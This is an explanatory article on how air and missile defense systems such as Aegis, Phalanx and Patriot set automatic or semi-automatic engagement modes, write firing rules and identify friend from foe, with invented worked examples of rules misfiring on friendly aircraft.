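# Automatic and Semi-Automatic Engagement Modes in Air and Missile Defense

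## What is an engagement mode, and why is it set before an attack?

An air and missile defense system detects aircraft and missiles with radar, identifies which are threats, and fires missiles or guns at them. For each object it detects, the system keeps a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and course. The engagement mode sets which steps towards firing the system takes itself and which need a person. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares or recommends an engagement but does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires at any object whose track meets the system's stored criteria unless an operator stops it.

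Systems that can work in this way include Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers; Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects a single ship at close range; and Patriot, the U.S. Army's mobile land-based missile system. Their crews choose the mode beforehand because the fastest missiles leave almost no time to choose it once they appear. As a result, people settle part of the decision to fire before they have seen the target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Avoiding such "friendly fire", which the military calls fratricide, depends on how well people can write engagement criteria in advance and how well a crew can supervise a system that applies them.

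### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Army's air and missile defense manual, FM 3-01 (2020), describes an engagement as a sequence that all the American services follow, though they name the steps differently. The sequence begins when a radar picks up an echo. At this point the crew knows only that the object may be of military interest. As more echoes arrive, the system joins the object's successive positions into a track.

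Classification comes next and determines whether the track is an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Identification then determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The manual defines classification more broadly, to include nationality, but a system can misjudge type and allegiance separately. It may correctly classify a track as an aircraft but misidentify whose it is. It may also mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, in which case the question of whose it is hardly arises.

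Threat evaluation works out what the object is heading for, and where and when it will strike. Weapons assignment picks the unit, launcher and missile, and pairs them with a radar if the interceptor needs guidance in flight. The engagement itself runs from launch to impact. Afterwards the crew or the system assesses the result and decides whether to shoot again.

How much of this work a person does varies by degree. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defense, describes a continuum from manual control to full autonomy. Under manual control, people perform most or all of the task. Under what he calls in-the-loop control, which includes Patriot's semi-automatic mode, they keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. In automatic mode, they are outside the loop, where they monitor the system and can intervene.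 The table is a simplification, because real systems divide the work in different ways.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Operator picks out and follows radar echoes | System | System |
| Classify | Operator | System; operator can check | System; operator can check if time allows |
| Identify | Operator, using IFF and outside reports | System proposes; operator adds outside information | System applies stored criteria; operator can overrule |
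| Judge threat, assign weapon | Operator | System recommends; operator accepts or changes | System |
| Fire | Operator | System, once the operator authorizes it | System, unless the operator stops it |
| Assess | Operator | System reports; operator decides on another shot | System can fire again; operator can stop it |

The modes in the last two columns differ less than their names suggest, because in both the computer has done most of the work before the operator intervenes. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the difference as management by consent versus management by exception. The system fires only after the operator agrees in the first, and fires unless the operator objects in the second.

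### Why silence does not prove hostility

The main tool for identifying aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe). A radar site or ship sends out a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder (a radio that replies automatically) should send back the correct reply. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the U.S. Congress, explains why both the challenge and the reply need encryption. An enemy who could copy the reply could pose as a friend, and one who could copy the challenge could trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves. So the codes have to change often, and somebody has to distribute them to every unit.

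A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of its identity. The aircraft may be hostile, neutral, or a friend whose transponder has failed. A transponder also does not answer a challenge that lacks the proper code, so a friendly aircraft may fail to reply if the codes at either end are out of date. The Office of Technology Assessment describes question-and-answer systems as just friend identifiers.

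How strongly a failure to answer suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on the proportion of friendly and hostile aircraft in the area. In a hypothetical case, 980 friendly and 20 hostile aircraft pass a battery. If equipment failures keep 5 percent of the friendly aircraft from answering, and none of the hostile ones answer, then 49 of the 69 aircraft that do not answer, or about 71 percent, are friendly. The same study's chapter on aircraft and ships, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, concluded without this calculation that where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and failure to answer will probably not justify firing.

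Positive evidence that a track is hostile has to come from other sources. A surveillance aircraft may have watched the track take off from an enemy airfield, or a receiver may pick up a radar that only the enemy uses. Some radars can detect the slight frequency shift that spinning engine blades cause in an echo. Each method has limits. Mountains can interrupt tracking, and the blade method identifies only the engine, which different aircraft may share. Even knowing the type of aircraft may not show which side it belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France both flew French-made aircraft.

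When the evidence doesn't show whether a contact is friendly or hostile, someone still has to decide how to treat it. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts an interceptor pilot defending a wide area, who initially assumes that an unknown may be a friend, with the defenders of an aircraft carrier, who assume that it is hostile until shown otherwise. Both policies make sense, because a carrier is a single, enormously valuable target and waiting is far more dangerous there.

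IFF does not help identify two kinds of missile that matter greatly to land-based defenses. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range missile that flies a mostly unpowered arc to its target. An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's emissions and is, according to the U.S. Army manual, the greatest threat to air defense radars. The aircraft that carries it usually launches it from beyond the defenders' reach. Neither missile sends a friendly reply, and a crew would not let either through because of who made it. Identifying these threats therefore depends mostly on classification. Once the system has labelled a track as a ballistic missile falling on a defended base, the track is almost automatically identified as hostile. A wrong label may therefore also remove the usual safeguard against shooting a friend.

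### The time budget

Ships have the least time to respond to missiles that fly just above the sea. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a low missile stays hidden until it rises above the radar horizon. Boord and Hoffman note that an attacker can exploit this by staying below the horizon for as long as possible. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) makes the same point about low-flying cruise missiles, which may also use terrain to hide their approach.

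The radar horizon in kilometers is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the missile's height, both in meters. This standard approximation allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For a hypothetical ship with its antenna at 15 m and a missile flying at 5 m, the horizon is 4.12 × (√15 + √5), or about 25 km. The missile covers that distance in about 84 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 m/s.

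The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ship wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km away, that its interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, and that the radar and launcher together need 15 seconds to form a track, compute a solution and fire.

| Invented example | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 84 s | 28 s |
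| Missile's last 5 km, too close to use | −17 s | −6 s |
| Interceptor's flight out to 5 km | −5 s | −5 s |
| Radar and launcher work | −15 s | −15 s |
| Left for a decision | 47 s | 2 s |

A trained officer can look at a track, ask a question and give an order in 47 seconds. With only two seconds, an operator who must press a button before the system acts will probably lose the shot. Doubling the height of the antenna to 30 m would add only about seven seconds against the faster missile.

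Automatic mode saves only decision time. If the ship had to make its first intercept at 10 km to leave room for a second attempt, the slower missile would still allow about 26 seconds for a decision. Against the faster one, the ship would be eight seconds short even with no time spent on a human decision, so no choice of mode would make that intercept possible. When time is short, the U.S. Army manual usually calls for firing two interceptors almost together instead of firing one, checking the result and firing again.

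These figures are illustrative, but published ones fall in the same range. A U.S. Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, describes anti-ship missiles flying at Mach 0.9 and above Mach 2 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound), and gives the time from first detection to engagement as less than a minute. If several missiles arrived together, an operator would have to divide that time among them.

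Ballistic missiles climb high and give more warning. Bertuccelli listed rough timings for a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer in charge to verify the launch, the predicted impact point and the identity of the track, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is 50 to 100 seconds before the interceptor launches, depending on how long the officer takes to verify. Iraq's Al Samoud missile had a total flight time of three to four minutes, which also had to include the interceptor's flight.

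On those numbers, a person could approve a shot at one incoming missile. Hawley is more doubtful. He argues that the details of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex, and the time too short, for direct human participation, and that the job demands more automation than Patriot's semi-automatic mode provides. He is a far more knowledgeable source on the system than a class presentation, but the two accounts may not conflict. Approving or rejecting a shot at a single track is a much smaller task than running the engagement, though a large salvo could leave too little time even for that.

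### Mode, criteria and orders

Because time is so short during an attack, people make many of the decisions beforehand. The engagement mode determines what the system may do without a person, and stored criteria determine which tracks it may act on. On warships, these criteria can take the form of doctrine statements, which are if-then rules in the combat system. The crew also has orders, which may be stricter than any of the software's rules.

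A hypothetical example shows how the rule, the mode and the commander's orders fit together. The rule selects any track that is closing on the ship faster than 250 m/s, below 100 m, within 20 km, and with no friendly IFF reply. A match produces a recommendation on a screen in semi-automatic mode and a launch in automatic mode. If friendly jets are returning low and fast, the commander may order the crew not to fire without permission from headquarters, but that order does not change the system's settings. Unless somebody changes the mode, rewrites the rule or makes the launchers unable to fire, a system in automatic mode will still launch at any track that matches, and the crew will have to stop each mistaken launch manually.

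Those orders start from the rules of engagement, a commander's directions on when force may be used. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* says that these rules convey the intent of political leaders and senior commanders and reflect legal and political limits. Software can store a speed limit or a map boundary, but it can hardly capture all of that intent. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, Patriot units shot at Scud ballistic missiles while under a permanent order to hold fire against aircraft. Crews could follow these opposite instructions only if the system told missiles and aircraft apart.

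Engagement authority is the right to order or permit a shot. It is held at a named level of command, which may be the battery or well above it. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* called for delegating this authority to the lowest practical level. It also called for regional commanders to agree in advance on criteria for engaging missiles, so that nobody had to negotiate during an attack. The exception was ballistic missile defense of the American homeland, which needs specific direction under authority delegated from the President. Control at a higher level brings in more information about who is flying where, but the call to that level uses some of the time available for the engagement.

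U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, so a battery that needs permission to shoot at aircraft may still fire on its own authority at a missile coming straight for its radar. Whether the track counts as an aircraft or a missile again depends on its classification.

In automatic mode, the crew sets goals for the system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of firing the weapon themselves. Engineers call this supervisory control. One hazard is automation bias, or relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. Operators may overlook problems the aid fails to detect or accept its wrong outputs. Hawley also warns that crews may trust the system too little and deny it the autonomy it needs to counter a mass attack.

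A mode error is an action that would be correct in one mode but is wrong in the mode the system is in. Even a careful operator can make one. For example, an officer who doubts a track may pause to call headquarters. This is right in semi-automatic mode, because the system will not fire until the officer orders it to, but in automatic mode it may launch a missile before the call ends.

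## How do warships store and apply firing rules?

American cruisers and destroyers store their doctrine statements in a computer called Command and Decision, the part of the Aegis combat system that controls the ship's radar and weapons. The Navy often calls these statements "doctrine", though they have little to do with a military's written teaching, which is also called doctrine.

Automation on this scale grew out of the anti-aircraft missile. Once radar directed the weapons, people could no longer run the sequence from detection to engagement by hand, because computers had to do the calculations that coordinate radar and weapons (Young, 1992, *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*). Aegis went to sea in 1983. Its radar can handle more than 100 targets at a time, according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving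 Navy commander. A dozen people on watch cannot assess that many tracks one by one, so they tell the computer beforehand which ones matter.

### Conditions and actions

Montgomery takes her list of conditions from a 1987 engineering paper by John Gersh. A statement can test a track's range, bearing, altitude or position on a grid. The crew can combine these to mark out an area, such as a sector facing a hostile coast. A statement can also test the track's speed and course, whether it is inbound or outbound, and its closest point of approach, which is how near it will pass if it holds its course. For a stationary ship, that distance is the track's range multiplied by the sine of the angle between its course and the direct line to the ship. For example, a track 20 km away and 6 degrees off that line will pass about 2 km from the ship. The remaining conditions are the track's IFF reply, the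 identity already assigned to it, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

This list does not cover a pilot's intentions or an airline's timetable. If an operator learns over the radio that a track is an airliner, that information can affect how a rule applies only after someone enters it as the track's identity.

The "then" half of a statement can give the track an identity, alert an operator, recommend an engagement or carry one out. Even giving a track an identity can lead to an engagement, because other statements can test for that identity. Suppose one statement labels any silent track from a certain stretch of coast "assumed hostile", and another engages any assumed hostile within 30 km. Together they could take a track from first detection to a missile launch without anybody judging it to be hostile, though an officer who read only the second statement might suppose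 that somebody had.

### Who writes the rules

*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) gives the fullest public account of how a ship prepares its statements. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center at Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the expected missions and the intelligence on the region. It drafts statements and recommends them to the captain, who approves them. Only the captain may activate them at sea, unless he or she delegates that power through written orders to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch.

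Montgomery's description broadly agrees with this. Operators gather the characteristics of likely threats, write both general statements and statements for particular threats, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. She adds that the statements set which sectors the radar concentrates on, so a poor guess about where an attack will come from could delay detection too.

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, supports this account, though it is not specific to Aegis. It requires the manuals to cover a "doctrine management function" through which a crew enters doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. It also requires a volume that helps senior personnel develop their ship's doctrine by setting out what the system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, and in different weather, sea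 states and radio conditions. With narrow exceptions, the volume must not recommend how to use the system in a tactical situation, so the ship chooses the thresholds.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of automated weapons are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system. Much remains adjustable on Aegis ships, because crews rewrite part of the firing logic for every deployment. But crews can only combine the firing conditions that engineers gave them, and must apply them to whatever tracks the radar produces.

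### The four settings

Scharre describes four settings for weapons engagements, ranging from manual control to automatic fire. The times in the table come from a simulator demonstration that Galluch's sailors gave him.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the radar track | Targets the track, works through the firing solution and fires | Well under a minute |
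| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Makes the final decision and fires | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still act before a missile leaves | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Targets and fires at any track that matches | Can stop the engagement | A few heartbeats |

Semi-Auto and Auto SM are both semi-automatic modes, because the ship fires nothing until a person acts. Only Auto-Special is automatic. The name "Auto SM" suggests an automatic mode, so a tired or newly arrived officer could easily misread it.

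The captain can set different modes for different types of target. One statement can apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. This lets the crew keep human approval wherever there is time for it. However, the ship may then be in more than one mode at once, so an operator who doubts a track needs to know which statement it matches to avoid a mode error.

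The manual shot was fast, but the sailors were handling one simulated track at a time and knew it was coming. Galluch told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats. He was concerned about a watch of ten or twelve people who are already directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. Crews therefore sort their doctrine statements by the kind of fight. They use non-saturation doctrine when they have time to examine each threat, and saturation doctrine when an attack would overwhelm the operators. Galluch would group the saturation statements so that one button activates them all.

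### The key that stops the missiles

Even with a statement activated, an Aegis ship cannot launch missiles until the tactical action officer turns a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout. When the key is inserted but not turned, a red light shows and no voltage can reach the missiles. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. Removing the key also disables them.

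During the Auto-Special demonstration, the officer kept the key at red until Galluch gave the order, turned it to green for the shot, then immediately turned it back to red. Montgomery describes the switch as part of a deliberate human break before engagement, which in practice means that a system capable of automatic fire needs human consent. Her account is not fully independent of Scharre's, since she cites him on the switch, but she also interviewed people who had operated Aegis.

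Used in this way, the key restores a form of human approval. In Semi-Auto or Auto SM, an operator authorizes an engagement of a particular track. Under Auto-Special, turning the key to green makes the weapons live, and the system may fire at every matching track while the key stays green. With a single simulated target on the screen, the two kinds of approval had the same effect. In a mass attack, the officer would have to leave the key at green for the automation to be useful, and would no longer approve individual shots.

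The crew could also intervene after launch. In the last demonstration, Galluch let the system fire a simulated missile and then ordered the sailors to abort, and they destroyed it in flight. This helps only if someone notices the mistake quickly. At a hypothetical average speed of 1,000 m/s, an interceptor would reach a target 10 km away in ten seconds.

Scharre considers the crew essential to the safety of the arrangement. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejects the idea that Aegis already amounts to an unsupervised hunting robot. He says the equivalent would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, point it towards enemy territory and have everybody get off.

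Galluch said that he had spent months at a time in the Persian Gulf with no doctrine active, but with the statements tested and ready. Activating them takes seconds, which may be too slow. The 900 m/s missile in the earlier time budget left only two seconds for a decision, so a captain facing such a threat would have to activate the statements before anything appeared, based on intelligence or rising tension.

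Montgomery argues this point with a fictional attack on the destroyer *Nitze* in the South China Sea. Supersonic missiles hit the ship while its key is turned off and its system is set to require permission before firing. The story doesn't show how likely such an attack is, but it illustrates the drawback of requiring a person to approve every launch. Montgomery argues that this drawback grows as faster missiles spread.

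### One rule and three tracks

Whether the captain can safely leave automatic fire on depends largely on how well the doctrine statement separates missiles from everything else. Here is the earlier hypothetical rule for low, fast targets, written as a doctrine statement. The thresholds and track figures are invented.

*If a track is in the air, within 20 km, below 100 m, closing faster than 250 m/s, and has given no valid military IFF reply, then engage it under Auto-Special.*

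Every condition has to hold before the system fires.

| Invented condition | Sea-skimming missile | Friendly jet, dead transponder | Airliner off its route |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within 20 km | Yes (18 km) | Yes (15 km) | Yes (16 km) |
| Below 100 m | Yes (5 m) | Yes (90 m) | No (3,000 m) |
| Closing faster than 250 m/s | Yes (300 m/s) | Yes (260 m/s) | No (180 m/s) |
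| No valid military IFF reply | Yes | Yes | Yes (civil reply only) |
| Result | System fires | System fires | System does not fire |

The system shoots at the missile, as the crew intended, and also at the jet. The radar measured the jet correctly and the computer applied the rule exactly, so nothing on the ship has malfunctioned. The people who wrote the rule assumed that only an enemy missile would come in so low and fast without answering, but this time a returning pilot with a broken radio did the same.

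The airliner does not match the rule because of its height and speed. IFF does not protect it here, since a civil transponder answers air traffic control but cannot give the coded military reply. If a crew worried about missiles that dive from high altitude removed the height condition and lowered the speed threshold to 170 m/s, the airliner would match. The crew could exempt any track that gives a civil reply, but an enemy can imitate that reply because it is unencrypted.

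The airliner has left its route, but this makes no difference here because the rule has no condition about routes. It would matter if another statement labelled tracks outside the normal airways as suspicious and an engagement rule used that label.

A track can also start or stop matching a rule as it moves. A jet at 150 m is above the rule's 100 m limit. If it descends at 10 m/s, it crosses the limit in five seconds and becomes a target, even though nobody aboard the ship has changed a setting. Measurement error also makes matches less certain. With a height error of 20 m, a jet at 110 m may appear to be at 90 m.

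Raising the speed threshold to 280 m/s would exclude the jet, at 260 m/s, and still match the missile at 300 m/s, but it would miss some missiles that the old threshold caught. The rule uses closing speed, which is lower for a missile that is not heading directly at the ship. At 25 degrees off the direct line, a 300 m/s missile closes at 300 × cos 25°, or about 272 m/s. From 18 km away, this missile would pass the ship at a distance of about 7.6 km and might be heading for an aircraft carrier there.

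The crew could instead require a closest point of approach within 2 km. This would spare a jet returning to the carrier, but would leave any missile aimed at the carrier to the operators. That may be acceptable for a ship defending only itself, but hardly for an escort, whose job is to protect the carrier.

### When two rules match

Suppose the crew keeps the original low-flyer rule and adds a return corridor for friendly aircraft. This second rule is also invented:

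*If a track is in the air, inside the return corridor, below 1,000 m and slower than 320 m/s, then recommend an engagement but wait for an operator.*

The jet flying home down the corridor matches both rules. One requires a launch and the other requires human approval, so the result depends on their precedence, meaning which rule the computer applies when they conflict.

| Which rule prevails | Friendly jet in the corridor | 300 m/s missile in the corridor | 900 m/s missile in the corridor |
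|---|---|---|---|
| Low-flyer rule | System fires | System fires | System fires |
| Corridor rule | Waits for operator | Waits for operator | System fires; too fast for the corridor rule |
| Whichever the crew activated last | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | System fires |

If the low-flyer rule prevails, the corridor does not protect this jet. Each rule would look sensible on its own, and an officer could activate the corridor rule, see it listed as active and tell the air wing that the route home is safe.

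If the corridor rule takes priority, the jet is safer, but the ship also has to wait for the operator's decision before firing at a subsonic missile on the same path. A missile 18 km away and flying at 300 m/s reaches the ship in 60 seconds. The allowances in the earlier time budget take up 37 seconds, leaving the operator 23 to decide. That may be enough for one track if the operator is looking at it.

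Letting the latest rule prevail is the least predictable choice, because the same statements would protect the jet or destroy it depending on the order in which someone entered them.

Neither Scharre nor Montgomery explains which order of precedence Aegis follows, but both show that such interactions concern its users. Galluch said that crews test how grouped statements overlap and what effect they have together. Montgomery attributes much of operators' low confidence in automatic operation to a poor understanding of how the statements interact. She names only one interviewee, a former air defense instructor, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem is. His remark deserves some weight, though, because as an instructor he would have seen what officers found difficult.

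Crews group their statements into fixed packages so that they have fewer combinations to test. Ten statements that can each be on or off allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and few ships could test them all. Three packages, used one at a time, leave only three. If a captain switches on an extra statement during a fight, the ship is using a combination the crew has not tested.

According to Galluch, when a ship arrives in its operating area, the crew first runs the weapons doctrine with the key at red or removed. This shows, without risk to anyone, whether anything in the local environment would have triggered a launch. The test works well for ordinary traffic but less well for rare cases. A low-flying friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, for example, may not appear that week, so the crew would have to create such a track artificially. Peaceful traffic also cannot show that a rule will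 catch a real missile.

Results from one day may not hold on the next. According to an article on the website of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), temperature, humidity, wind and sea state strongly affect how radar energy travels. They can change the range at which the radar starts a track and how steadily it maintains that track, so they affect which missile doctrine a crew should select.

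### A rule sees only the track

The examples so far have assumed one accurate track for each object, but such tracks are hard to produce. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes a processor that Johns Hopkins engineers built for a different naval radar. Each antenna sweep could involve 20 million detection opportunities. Filtering cut these to about 4,000 raw hits, then 1,200, then 900 candidate contacts, and finally about 140 track updates. The engineers measured a steady level of one false track, even when the system was following 300 or more tracks.

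Ships that share tracks can also mistake one aircraft for two. Lee and colleagues write that in the 1980s, ships and aircraft could determine their own positions only to within a few miles, and their rotating radars were often out of line with true north. Two ships watching one aircraft could therefore report it in two places, creating two tracks in the shared picture. This could cause an otherwise sound firing rule to fail. If a friendly jet answered one ship's challenge, its track could be labeled friendly while the duplicate, a few miles away, carried no reply and matched a rule for silent tracks.

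The engineers responded with software that automatically aligned the ships' coordinates and merged duplicate tracks. It matched tracks correctly at least 98 percent of the time and wrongly joined two different objects less than 1 percent of the time. Both kinds of error matter to a firing rule because a missed merger can leave a friend without its label, and a wrong merger can give a friend's label to an enemy. These figures describe equipment from several decades ago, so they are weak evidence of the error rate on a modern ship.

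### Ships without Aegis

American aircraft carriers and amphibious landing ships use a different combat system, the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS). According to Bath (2020), a comparison of naval combat systems, SSDS is used on ships that protect themselves at short range with the Rolling Airframe Missile or with guns such as Phalanx. It improves a ship's defense by coordinating its existing sensors and weapons, without making any one of them perform better. SSDS can automate the whole sequence from detection to engagement using identification and engagement statements, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

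SSDS's stored rules resemble those of Aegis, but its job is to protect the ship from missiles that are already close. It has fewer kinds of engagement to manage, and there is less doubt about where a track is going when it is at short range and heading straight for the ship. *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (2001) describes a larger, later version, the Mk 2, which went beyond this task by adding air control and tactical data links. The Navy intended it for the carrier *Ronald Reagan*. Data links show a crew more of the surrounding traffic, but they also bring in other ships' tracking errors.

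SSDS can respond to a match without launching a missile. The Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* explains that SSDS recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, acts on its own. It can fire weapons, jam an incoming missile's radar, or release a decoy or a cloud of chaff (metallic strips that produce false radar echoes). Some of these responses do far less harm than others when used by mistake. Releasing chaff at a friendly jet only wastes the chaff, so a crew could reasonably accept looser criteria for automatic decoys than for automatic missiles.

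### Guns that search, track and fire by themselves

Phalanx, a smaller system still, is a 20 mm rotary gun on a mount with its own search radar, tracking radar and computer. It can engage without the ship's main combat system. The search radar finds an object, and the tracking radar follows it while the computer works out where to aim. Once the gun fires, the radar also follows the bullets, and the computer measures how far they miss and corrects the aim until they hit the target.

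Public descriptions usually list the gun's firing criteria as whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could still hit the ship. The criteria do not include whether the object is friendly, so the crew has to hold the gun's fire to protect a friendly aircraft that meets them. This risk is limited because the gun fires at short range, and very few friendly aircraft have reason to fly fast and straight at a warship from so close. If the gun opened fire at a hypothetical 1.5 km, a missile at 300 m/s would be five seconds from the ship, and one at 900 m/s less than two.

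The Dutch-built Goalkeeper works the same way but has a heavier 30 mm gun. It too has separate radars for searching and tracking, and it ranks several approaching targets so that it can move from one to the next. Its tracking radar uses two frequency bands, which helps it track sea-skimming missiles, whose reflection in the water can appear on radar as a second target below the surface.

Crews of both guns have far less freedom than an Aegis doctrine board. They can adjust limits and choose when the gun may fire, but they cannot write a new kind of rule for a new region. But they also have much less to misunderstand, because there are no overlapping statements and few objects can meet the criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation's claim that fielding largely determines the conditions for oversight fits these guns better than it fits Aegis.

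Many ships carry both kinds of automation. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists Phalanx among the main components of the Aegis combat system. Phalanx has its own radar and firing criteria, so deactivating an Auto-Special statement would not necessarily stop the gun from firing. The crew therefore has to know the state of both.

### What remains secret

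Public sources describe the form of a doctrine statement but not the contents of the ones ships carry. The actual thresholds and the statements written for particular regions are secret, because an enemy who knew that a ship fired automatically only at targets below a certain height could fly above that height. The Navy would not even let Scharre record the exact words sailors used to give and acknowledge orders.

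Montgomery notes that the rate at which the Aegis radar reports contacts that do not exist, or misses ones that do, is also classified. She suspects it is high enough to lower operators' confidence but offers no figure. Without that rate and the thresholds, nobody outside the Navy can calculate how often a given statement would cause a ship to fire at the wrong object.

Little official test information is public. DOT&E issued a classified report on a recent Aegis version in March 2025. The public summary for that fiscal year mentions continuing concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the radar and the Aegis Display System. If the displays freeze or fail during an attack, the crew may be unable to see which tracks the active statements have matched.

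## How do Patriot and other land-based systems decide to fire?

An Aegis ship has its radar, launchers and captain in one hull, while Patriot spreads the same work over trucks and trailers in several places. Two levels of command can take part in a single Patriot shot. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) is one of the most detailed public accounts of how the system picks a target. The Army has changed the software many times since then, so the manual is a guide to the original design, not to a battery in service today.

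### The battery and its battalion

A firing battery has one radar, a power plant, radio masts, up to eight launchers and a control truck called the engagement control station. The crew points the radar towards the expected threat, and it steers its beam electronically instead of rotating. During a battle, the control truck is the only crewed part of the battery's firing equipment. A tactical control officer and a tactical control assistant work at two consoles, and a third soldier runs the radios.

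According to Bertuccelli, the officer judges a target's identity and decides whether to engage, and the assistant fires. The 1987 manual divides the work between the two consoles in the truck, with one operator starting and monitoring engagements and the other making sure that no friendly aircraft is among the targets.

A battalion has up to six batteries. The battalion's control truck, called the information and coordination central, has no radar, but its computer merges the batteries' tracks and determines which battery is best placed to fire. If two batteries identify the same aircraft differently and the computer cannot resolve the conflict, the tactical director or an assistant decides. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army handbook, the battalion and brigade directors discuss identification on one voice circuit while their assistants discuss engagements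 on another. Any doubt about whose aircraft is being tracked therefore has to pass from the director to the assistant in the truck before it affects the firing.

Above the brigade stands the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, as Hawley explains.

A full Patriot battery of eight launchers originally had 32 missiles ready to fire, four on each launcher. A launcher loaded with the smaller PAC-3 missile carries 16, which raises the total to 128, and a single mode setting in one truck can govern all of them.

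### Scoring a track

Before the battery can fight, it has to load its computer with data such as the radar's position, the places it must defend and the criteria for telling friend from enemy. The battalion normally enters the data that all its batteries share and sends it to them by data link. This keeps the batteries consistent, but it also means that a badly drawn boundary would reach all of them.

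Patriot identifies aircraft by a points score rather than by if-then statements like those on Aegis. A track gains points for friendly behavior, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and loses them for hostile signs, such as jamming, entering a prohibited area or appearing suddenly. The computer recalculates the score every few seconds and labels the track hostile, unknown, assumed friend or friend. A valid encrypted IFF reply overrides the score and makes the track a "true friend".

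The real point values are secret. In the invented example below, the system classifies a track as friendly if its total is +8 or more and hostile if it is −8 or less. The same friendly jet, with a failed transponder, flies home by two different routes.

| Invented criterion | Points | Jet in the corridor | Jet taking a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the safe-passage corridor | +6 | +6 | 0 |
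| Keeps to the agreed safe speed | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Enters a restricted area | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Pops up suddenly | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | +10 (friend) | −9 (hostile) |

A pilot who is short of fuel might well take the shortcut. In the earlier Aegis example, the ship fired only if a track met every condition, so a single mismatch was enough to prevent an engagement. Here, two weak signs together are enough for the system to treat the jet as hostile, even though neither would be enough alone.

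Crews cannot change the points, but they can choose between three point sets, for peacetime, rising tension and war. If the invented peacetime set subtracted only one point for popping up, the jet on the shortcut would score −6 and remain unknown. Crews also draw the corridors and areas. They have a degree of freedom between those of an Aegis doctrine board and a Phalanx crew.

Identification has automatic and manual settings that are separate from the engagement mode. The U.S. Army manual describes automatic identification as preferable, even when a higher headquarters holds the authority to identify, on the grounds that the computer is faster and more consistent. A battery can therefore be in semi-automatic mode while the computer labels tracks as hostile, and the operator who authorizes a shot may be relying on a label that no person has checked.

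### From hostile track to target

The weapons control status determines which tracks the computer may engage on its own, so a hostile label alone does not lead to a launch. The battery applies a status to its whole area and can apply a different one to particular zones within it.

| Track's identity | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | No | No | No |
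| Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | No; an operator still can |

If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to weapons tight. A hold zone can protect friendly aircraft where they refuel or patrol, even when the crew has misidentified one. An operator can manually engage any track, but if it is labeled a friend, the operator must first relabel it as hostile.

The computer then checks whether each eligible track threatens a place on the battery's list of defended assets, which the crew ranks from 1 to 8. The battery does not defend itself unless somebody has put it on the list. For each threat, the computer calculates the time left to launch by subtracting the interceptor's flight time from the time the aircraft needs to reach the asset. For example, if the aircraft needs 70 seconds and the interceptor needs 30, the crew has 40 seconds to launch. A negative result means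 the aircraft could reach the asset before being intercepted.

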